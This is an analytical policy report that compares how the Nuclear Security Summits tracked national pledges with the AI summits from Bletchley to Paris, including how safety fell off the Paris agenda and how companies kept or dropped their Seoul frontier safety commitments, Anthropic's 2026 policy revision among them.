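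Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, give these totals for the four meetings:

| Summit | Countries | National pledges | Joint statements | Progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | 70+ | None | None |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | 100+ | 13 | 49 |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | 100+ | 14 | 49 |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | 100+ | 12 | 51 |

### How Ukraine gave up its uranium

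Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up half its HEU by the end of that year and the rest by the Seoul summit. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) reports that Ukraine returned 56 kilograms of spent HEU fuel to Russia during 2010, and that in December the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced the removal of 50 kilograms of fresh HEU fuel from research institutes in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol.

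In September 2011 the American and Ukrainian governments formalised the promise in a memorandum. The United States agreed to help Ukraine remove the material, convert its reactors to low-enriched uranium and build a new research facility, at an expected cost of more than $60 million. Ukraine was free of HEU in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol. Cann and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the conflict would have increased the risk of theft if the uranium had still been in Ukraine.

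The pledge was easy to check because it had two dates and a clear end point. Ukraine also had a partner with money and a specialised agency to do much of the work. Once the uranium was gone, no one had to keep reviewing the pledge, and a later government could not easily reverse it. Few other pledges are this simple; a new training centre, for example, needs staff and money every year.

### What the completion figures measure

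Two American non-governmental groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked the pledges. Governments had completed about 60 per cent of the 2010 pledges after one year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011). By February 2012 they had completed about 80 per cent of 67 pledges. The two groups' 2016 report puts completion at more than 90 per cent by the Seoul summit, but it counts only 60 pledges from 2010.

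Part of that last increase may come from the smaller total, since about 54 completed pledges would be 80 per cent of 67 but 90 per cent of 60. Some of it was real progress, as Ukraine and Mexico both got rid of their last HEU in March 2012. The White House reported that governments had made more than 260 national pledges across the first three summits and carried out over three-quarters of them.

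For 2012, the groups counted only the pledges that the White House had published, because most other governments had not released their national statements. They left out the communiqué because they considered it too vague to assess. To decide whether a government had kept a pledge, they searched public documents, and in later reports they relied mainly on governments' own progress reports. They sent drafts to embassies in Washington for comment but had no inspectors. Claims of uranium removal are easier to trust than most others because the receiving country can confirm them.

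Some pledges were also very easy to keep. Chile had removed its 18 kilograms of HEU before the leaders met in 2010, and Britain had ratified a treaty on nuclear terrorism the previous September. The United States and Russia promised to sign an agreement on disposing of plutonium and signed it at the summit. Harder pledges took longer. The Obama administration said it was speeding up ratification of two nuclear security treaties, but by early 2012 Congress had not passed the necessary legislation.

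The 2018 report gives a much larger total, more than 935 commitments. This can't be a count of promises in the same sense, since the White House figures for all four summits add up to only about 350. The report lists many things that governments said they had done, such as Argentina's hosting of a meeting of sherpas. The Arms Control Association's press release for the report, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, calls the 935 items "actions", which seems more accurate.

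A high completion rate is also weak evidence that governments promised enough. Michelle Cann, who worked on several of the assessments, warned in 2012 that the existing commitments "will not get the job done", according to the Arms Control Association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*.

The physical results are better evidence. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015, and governments recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of it. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 2,000 tonnes in the world's civilian and military programmes. But terrorists need only enough for one bomb, so clearing poorly guarded sites can matter more than the total weight removed.

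### How the series ended

The organisers never meant the summits to be permanent. In 2012 they thought the 2014 meeting in The Hague might be the last, but leaders agreed to one more. Holgate wrote in the 2018 report that "summit fatigue" had clearly driven the decision to stop in 2016. Rotating hosts don't make an early end inevitable, since the G20 also rotates hosts and has kept its summits going for much longer.

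The United States invited all 53 participants from The Hague to the final summit, and only Russia declined. Those who came approved action plans for five existing bodies:

- the United Nations, for carrying out treaties and Security Council rules against nuclear terrorism;
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency in Vienna, for guidance, training and help to governments;
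- Interpol, for police work against nuclear smuggling;
- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary group that the United States and Russia founded in 2006, for exercises and workshops;
- the Global Partnership, a group of donor countries that grew out of the G8, for funding.

No single body took over the whole summit process, and Russia had a strong position in several of the organisations that took over parts of it. Holgate later listed Russian efforts to undermine the summits' legacy among the reasons for disappointing results.

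To keep the sherpas in touch, 40 governments, the UN and Interpol set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Under its founding statement, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016), members are to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference and assess whether governments are carrying out their summit pledges. They may also recommend another summit to their leaders. Any country that shares the group's goals can join. Canada convened the group first, followed by Jordan, with Hungary and Argentina due to take over. The statement does not provide for staff or a budget.

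### After the last summit

The IAEA held a ministerial conference on nuclear security in December 2016, eight months after the final summit. American diplomats spent months trying to persuade countries to keep bringing pledges. Holgate says this effort largely failed, and that by 2018 officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' promises.

Public information declined too. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2019 Chapter 3. Nuclear Security* (2019) found that governments tended to publish less about their efforts in 2018 than in 2017. The reason was unclear, though the report noted that some countries might already have done most of what was needed. According to Holgate's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), a 2023 index found that only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their progress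 in the past two years. The summits had a different list of countries, so this share is only roughly comparable with the earlier figure of over 90 per cent.

Holgate (2025) describes a field in "regression". The Contact Group is moribund. The Global Initiative has suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together, and the Global Partnership has shifted its attention to chemical and biological threats. Eleven sets of joint commitments from the summits became IAEA circulars, which other countries could join later. Most are now dormant, and new countries have joined only the one on insider threats in the past five years.

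The IAEA has continued to work on nuclear security, but with less support. Contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, but by 2025 both the money and the number of donors were shrinking. In 2024 the agency sent only three expert missions to review countries' nuclear security, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. Its members adopted a joint declaration at their 2020 conference, as Scoop's *Radioactive material 'a magnet for malicious intent'* reported, but in 2024 some governments blocked agreement on the conclusions.

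Still, the IAEA's routine work goes on. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) describes a meeting of the IAEA's guidance committee attended by 49 countries. According to Shimizu's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026), the agency's board discussed that year's review of nuclear security in March 2026. Governments also agreed on two new joint statements at the 2024 conference, so the gift basket has not disappeared entirely.

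Other achievements have outlasted the summits. A stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after years without enough ratifications, and its members are due to hold a review conference in 2027. Indonesia and Poland became free of HEU in the months after the last summit. Japan and the United States had promised in 2016 to remove HEU fuel from a research facility at Kyoto University. They took up nuclear security in a bilateral commission, so they did not need another summit to keep working together.

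Some loss of attention was probably unavoidable. Governments had dealt with many of the easier cases, and the remaining holders of civilian HEU seem unwilling or unable to give it up. Holgate calls the decline partly a natural result of earlier success. But she also points to new dangers, including Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear sites and renewed interest in plutonium fuels, so governments still have work to do.

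### Which conditions a secretariat could replace

Having a date for the next summit clearly helped. Cann and colleagues call each coming summit a "forcing mechanism" because leaders did not want to look weak on security in front of one another. Ukraine met its deadline in the month of the Seoul summit, and the treaty on nuclear material gained its last necessary ratifications just before the final summit in Washington. A secretariat could have set dates and reminded governments of them, but the IAEA already did much of this. Its December 2016 conference had a fixed date and experienced staff but drew few new pledges. A meeting of ministers and officials in Vienna evidently put less pressure on governments than a summit of national leaders.

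American commitment is harder to separate from the other causes, because all four summits took place while Obama was president. South Korea and the Netherlands showed that other governments could host successfully, but the United States still paid for much of the work and took in some of the nuclear material. A secretariat would have needed a large budget to replace this help, and it could not have made a new American president care about nuclear security. By 2025 the Trump administration was cutting the programmes and staff involved.

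The small number of participants made meetings manageable, but the freedom to make promises without everyone's consent may have mattered more. A group of countries could offer a gift basket even if others disliked it, while a few governments could block a joint text at the IAEA. Holgate doubts that the move from about 50 countries to the IAEA's 170 members explains the disappointing conference in December 2016, since the governments arguing there were mostly those that had been active at the summits.

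The narrow subject gave governments tasks they could finish, especially removing uranium from research reactors. It also left out military stocks, the most contentious part of the problem. A secretariat could have helped keep this focus, but only while governments agreed on it. After 2016, disputes about military material and disarmament returned at the IAEA, even though it has a permanent staff.

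A small secretariat would have been most useful for keeping records. It could have published every pledge in one place, asked about late ones and briefed new officials on what their leaders had promised. During the summits, two non-governmental groups did part of this work with money from private foundations. The Contact Group later took on assessing the pledges, but it had no staff of its own and depended on officials whose governments were losing interest.

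## The Paris AI Action Summit: how safety lost its place on the agenda

The Nuclear Security Summits kept to one narrow subject through four meetings in three countries. The AI summits began similarly, with about 30 governments and a focus on the severe risks of the most advanced systems. In February 2025 the third host, France, invited about 90 countries to a renamed summit with five themes. Safety was now part of one theme, and governments adopted a statement that contained almost nothing about severe risks.

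### The agenda at Bletchley Park and Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems in keeping AI under human control. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. They expected to continue this work at "future international AI Safety Summits".

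The declaration also covers privacy, bias and help for developing countries. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people took part, and they disagreed over which risks should come first. They agreed to return to some more ambitious ideas in South Korea and France, including putting voluntary commitments into law, making developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and letting governments test models early in training. This list was the closest the summits had to an agenda carried forward from one to the next, but it was only Britain's summary of a discussion and did not oblige later hosts to take up any of it.

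Safety kept a central place in Seoul six months later, partly because Britain was still helping to run the meeting. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the leaders' session. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned a modest form of review by asking a few participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. Leaders also attached to their declaration a plan for cooperation on safety science, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers back to the Bletchley talks on testing.

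South Korea widened the agenda for the Seoul summit. Before it began, Yoon and Sunak published a joint article about "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. But governments also took on new safety work. They agreed to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the same summit.

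France co-chaired the summit with India, the next host. South Korea had co-chaired the Seoul summit with Britain, the previous host, which wanted its own initiatives to continue. India had joined the Bletchley Declaration but had less of a stake in it than Britain did, and by the time of the Paris summit Sunak was no longer Britain's prime minister.

### What France changed

The five themes of the Paris summit were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). Safety came under the trust theme, as *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, explained before the meeting. France added two days on science, a cultural weekend and dozens of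 side events to the two official days. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that France presented the summit as AI's equivalent of a climate COP. The summit resembled a COP more in size than in procedure, since France was free to drop any subject from the earlier summits. Campos and Touzet report that the programme had no session for companies to follow up on their Seoul promises. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes as a member of the AI safety community, recalls that participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned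 at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has six numbered paragraphs, and the one on safety is three sentences long. In it, governments link the benefits of AI to "Trust and Safety", praise the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise more work on information integrity and transparency. The list of Seoul signatories below comes from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

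| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Main aims | Understanding frontier risks and making policies for them | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and cooperation |
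| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm, misuse and problems of control | Thresholds for severe risk | None named |
| Safety research | Support for an international research network | Cooperation on safety science | No mention of the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report |
| Earlier promises | None yet | Some participants to report on their Bletchley commitments | Governments "note" the voluntary commitments |
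| Next step | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit | Follow-up at four other events, with no safety task for any of them |

The statement's most telling omission is the work on thresholds, which governments had set themselves to finish by the Paris summit. Readers can't tell from the statement whether governments finished this work, postponed it or gave it up.

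China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists no Chinese minister. China signed again in Paris. Dennis and colleagues had called its return one of three tests of the summit's success, though the Paris text asked for very little and so was easier to sign.

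### The case for a wider agenda

Most countries have no company capable of building a frontier model, but AI will still affect their workers, schools and electricity supply. In remarks published by the United Nations, the UN Secretary-General warned in Paris of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". France wanted to help poorer countries through cheaper and freely available models. Organisers expected philanthropies and businesses to put an initial $500 million, and up to $2.5 billion over five years, into public-interest projects, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025).

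The statement includes some concrete steps on these subjects. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, supported a network of observatories on jobs, and announced a platform for public-interest AI. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the shift from existential threats to sustainability, human rights and the future of work. In an analysis, eTrade for all called the summit a success for similar reasons.

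A wider agenda also suited France. It had freely available models from its start-up Mistral and plenty of low-carbon nuclear power for data centres, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment. Konstantinos Komaitis argues in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that governments compete to host these summits for prestige, much as they do with the Olympic Games. Britain also had an interest in presenting itself as a leader on safety, so national interest doesn't discredit the French case, but it does mean that the agenda can change with the strengths of the next host.

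Critics objected to what France took out. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called a leaked draft a "wasted opportunity". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it about technical research or government testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, also criticised the absence of the earlier summits' safety commitments, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

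Before the Paris summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that a broad agenda would overlap with the work of the G20, the OECD and UN bodies. Presidents and chief executives can't attend every AI meeting, and she expected them to skip a summit without a clear purpose of its own. She also thought promises on many subjects would accumulate from summit to summit until no one could track them. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that no other international forum dealt exclusively with the safety of advanced AI.

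Governments could discuss jobs, energy and development elsewhere, but they had nowhere else to review their promises about frontier AI. The critics' case therefore rests on more than a preference for one set of risks over another. France could also have kept a review without giving up any of its themes, for example by spending one hour of the week-long programme on thresholds in the "Trust" track.

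France also made little progress on its own priorities. On 4 February 2025, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that negotiators had also cut back the language on human rights, job protection and the environment. No government promised to act on any job losses an observatory might measure.

### Who refused to sign

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit statement. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that did sign, while the Canadian list has 60. The Canadian list includes 23 of the 29 Bletchley participants. Besides the United States and Britain, it omits Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other Bletchley countries refused to sign, but a missing name could also mean that a government was slow to decide or had not sent anyone with the authority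 to sign.

Vice-President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he wanted to talk about opportunity instead. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral institutions, diversity and the environment.

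The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Campos and Touzet read this as a possible defence of the Bletchley agenda. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI thought Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States. Britain could have had both motives, and if it wanted to please Washington, it had good reason to give a different explanation in public. Days later, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with either motive.

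### Why safety receded

France made the biggest change, replacing "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name, more than five months before Donald Trump won the American election. In November 2023 Britain still expected France to host an "AI Safety Summit", but by May 2024 governments called it the "AI Action Summit" in the Seoul text that Transformer quotes. Preparations were also under way by that summer. Singh and Verdier, who chaired a working group on AI governance with members from 29 states, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months before the summit. They describe its approach as broad, though it did cover safety frameworks.

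The French organisers also doubted the case for focusing on severe risks. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers therefore had little reason to make these risks prominent on the agenda, regardless of who was US president.

American influence on the wording is harder to judge. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections, but it may have relied on the same report. If the United States did make these demands, France met only the one on existential risk. The final statement, which has "Inclusive and Sustainable"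 in its title, discusses sustainability at length and refers to several UN initiatives. If France had been determined to win Washington's signature, it would presumably have cut those parts too.

An early draft of the summit statement promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to Hersey (2025) in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. Negotiators later reduced this to a line that merely notes the commitments, and dropped the network of AI safety institutes from the text. The weaker line was already in the 30 January draft that Transformer published. The safety paragraph is identical in that draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, and in the final version. EU governments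 had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

Vance's speech on 11 February therefore can't explain the weak paragraph. Earlier American pressure might explain it, since Trump had taken office on 20 January and Hersey does not date the version with the monitoring promise. American diplomats could have objected in those ten days, or French officials could have removed the promise to avoid an objection. But this would explain only the loss of one useful sentence, and France had already designed the summit around other subjects.

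The change of US government affected the meeting more than its agenda. Under Joe Biden the United States had joined both earlier declarations, and its officials might have pressed France to keep more of their content. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office and sent a delegation without technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). His administration did not remove safety from the French agenda, but it ensured that the United States, the most powerful participant, would not ask France to restore it.

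Broader participation made the statement vaguer. Jessica Galissaire, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025), said that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with platitudes. CSIS also thought the larger attendance made consensus much harder. This helps explain why negotiators weakened the language on rights and jobs as well as safety.

The size of the meeting is a poor explanation for the near-disappearance of severe risks, however. Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and all five signed in Paris. No published account names a newly invited country that objected to similar language. France also chose the size of the meeting and didn't need unanimity, since it issued the statement without the United States and Britain. It could have let a smaller group of willing governments make a separate promise on frontier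 AI, like the "gift baskets" at the Nuclear Security Summits.

Political priorities were changing across Europe too, so another European host might have moved in the same direction. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one "is focused on action". Within hours the Commission dropped its proposal for an AI liability law. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had become the EU's main concern. These priorities help explain why European governments readily accepted the French agenda.

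### What a standing agenda could have saved

If the AI summits had followed a rule like rule 16 of the climate talks, which carries unfinished items forward automatically, the thresholds for severe risk would have appeared on the Paris agenda as overdue work. France could still have added its five themes, but to drop the thresholds it would have had to propose this openly and get the other governments to agree. Bouverot could still have argued that catastrophic risks were science fiction, but her view alone could not have prevented a debate about them.

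Such an item might have produced a modest result, such as a list of the governments that had worked on thresholds and a new date for the rest. The early draft promised "clear monitoring", which suggests that some negotiators would have accepted at least that much. Velasco's proposal was lighter than a formal rule. She wanted hosts to agree on aims for the next several years and on working groups that would continue from one summit to the next. A group on thresholds that began in Seoul would have had papers to present in Paris, even if France had not asked for them.

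A standing agenda could not have produced American consent. The Trump administration refused to sign a statement that contained almost nothing about severe risks, and a formal review of safety promises would have given it one more reason to refuse or to stay away. Rule 16, the agenda rule in the climate talks, can't produce consent either. The other governments could have held the review without the United States, just as they signed the statement without it. But they would have been reviewing promises that depend heavily on American companies, without support from the government best placed to enforce them.

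## The Seoul company commitments: a deadline with no one appointed to review it

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the opening day of the Paris summit, 10 February 2025. The British and South Korean governments announced the promise but appointed no one to check whether the companies kept it, so non-profit groups and university researchers did so.

### What the companies promised

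Nine of the 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China), now called Z.ai. Magic and Nvidia (United States) and 01.AI and MiniMax (China) joined later, bringing the total to 20. Officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

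The companies made eight commitments, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would assess the severe risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

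One threshold in Anthropic's framework, for example, is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. For such a model, the company uses filters to block dangerous answers and guards the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. If these safeguards weren't good enough, the Seoul promise would require the company to hold the model back.

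The companies accepted much looser terms on reporting. They agreed to publish information about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They would give more detail to trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could apparently comply by saying that no outsiders do.

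The Seoul commitments don't require anyone to receive the frameworks, judge them or ask about missing ones. They set one deadline and no date for a second round. A company that changes its approach must explain why in a public update, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

The companies also said governments should help define the thresholds. But the governments' work on thresholds disappeared from the Paris agenda, so the companies had no common standard for theirs.

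### Results at the deadline

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker as the Paris summit opened. The tracker graded the original 16 companies from A to F on whether they had published a framework covering every part of the Seoul promise, and on the framework's quality. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

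The grades were harsher than this tally suggests. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including those that had published on time, so a company could count as having met the commitments and still get a mediocre grade.

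The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, of how companies carried them out. This caveat applies more to the difference between a B- and a C than to the six failing grades, because anyone can check whether a framework exists. At the end of 2025, six of the original 16 companies still had no framework for severe risks.

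Some of the frameworks that appeared just before the deadline also had large exceptions. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta limited some of its security measures to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

### The count since then

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. By December 2025 the 20 signatories stood as follows, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

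| Position | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | 2 | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

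*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies broke the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from four other countries.

The deadline seems to have hurried some companies. More than half of the frameworks that existed by November 2025 were published that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But an earlier version of METR's list, from when xAI's framework was still a draft, already had 11 of the 12 companies, and only Nvidia has joined since. In the climate round, most of the late parties eventually filed, with another conference approaching and a committee writing to them, whereas no one had the job of writing to Inflection AI.

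The companies also promised more than publishing a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12 frameworks. Nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six have all three, namely those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On METR's reading, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the central promise from Seoul. Cohere's framework deals mainly with other problems, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

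METR had not updated this analysis by November 2026, and no one else seems to have published a newer count of all 20. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers seven of the signatories. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai still had not. Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its framework, but this is based on the company's own survey response.

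### Who does the reviewing

The outside reviewers are non-profits and academics. Neither the summits nor the signatories gave them a mandate or a budget, and they rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. Some groups follow the Seoul promises, while Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on an earlier set of pledges, from 2023, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent.

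| Reviewer | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 16 Seoul signatories | Published policies and any public evidence that companies follow them |
| METR | 12 published frameworks | The texts of the frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine leading companies | Public documents and a survey that five companies answered |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' pledges to the White House | Publicly disclosed behaviour |

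None of these reviewers is entirely detached. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, though it says that listing a framework is not an endorsement. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the seven experts who assign its grades share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out.

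Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It said its customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint about the grade may be fair, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since the Seoul text makes no exception for open models.

Working from public documents also leaves basic questions unanswered. The institute's panel couldn't establish which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. It found that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An official reviewer might not have learned more, because the companies never agreed to open their records to one. But it could have asked all 20 signatories the same questions and publicly named those that didn't answer.

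Governments had little opportunity to discuss any of these findings. The Paris summit had no session on the Seoul promises, and The Midas Project issued its press release eight days after the summit closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which many governments back, cites work by METR, Wang and colleagues, and the French non-profit SaferAI. Officials who read the report could therefore find the assessments, but no company has to respond to them at a summit.

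### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and several companies later modelled theirs on it. In the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. On 24 February 2026, in the week after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

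Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

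A more technical reason is that the thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also says that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, may be impossible for one developer alone.

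The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards but moves much of the stronger protection into its recommendations for the industry. In return, it promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

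Under the Seoul text, Anthropic had to inform no one but the public, and it did so that day with a long explanation. It did not need permission from the British or South Korean government or from the other signatories. The next AI summit was 16 months away.

The Seoul commitments can be read as allowing the change or as forbidding it. The companies had said that their approaches to all eight commitments might evolve, and the promise to stop is part of the fourth, so Anthropic could arguably change it as long as it published its reasons. But a promise not to deploy a dangerous model means very little if a company can withdraw it by publishing a blog post. There is no reviewer to decide between these readings, so each commentator has chosen one.

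*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one of the most careful outside assessments. They first reacted rather negatively, because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. A footnote in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger very costly measures. They concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

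They were less satisfied with the new reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The policy requires an independent review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has cut significant parts from the published version.

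Many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

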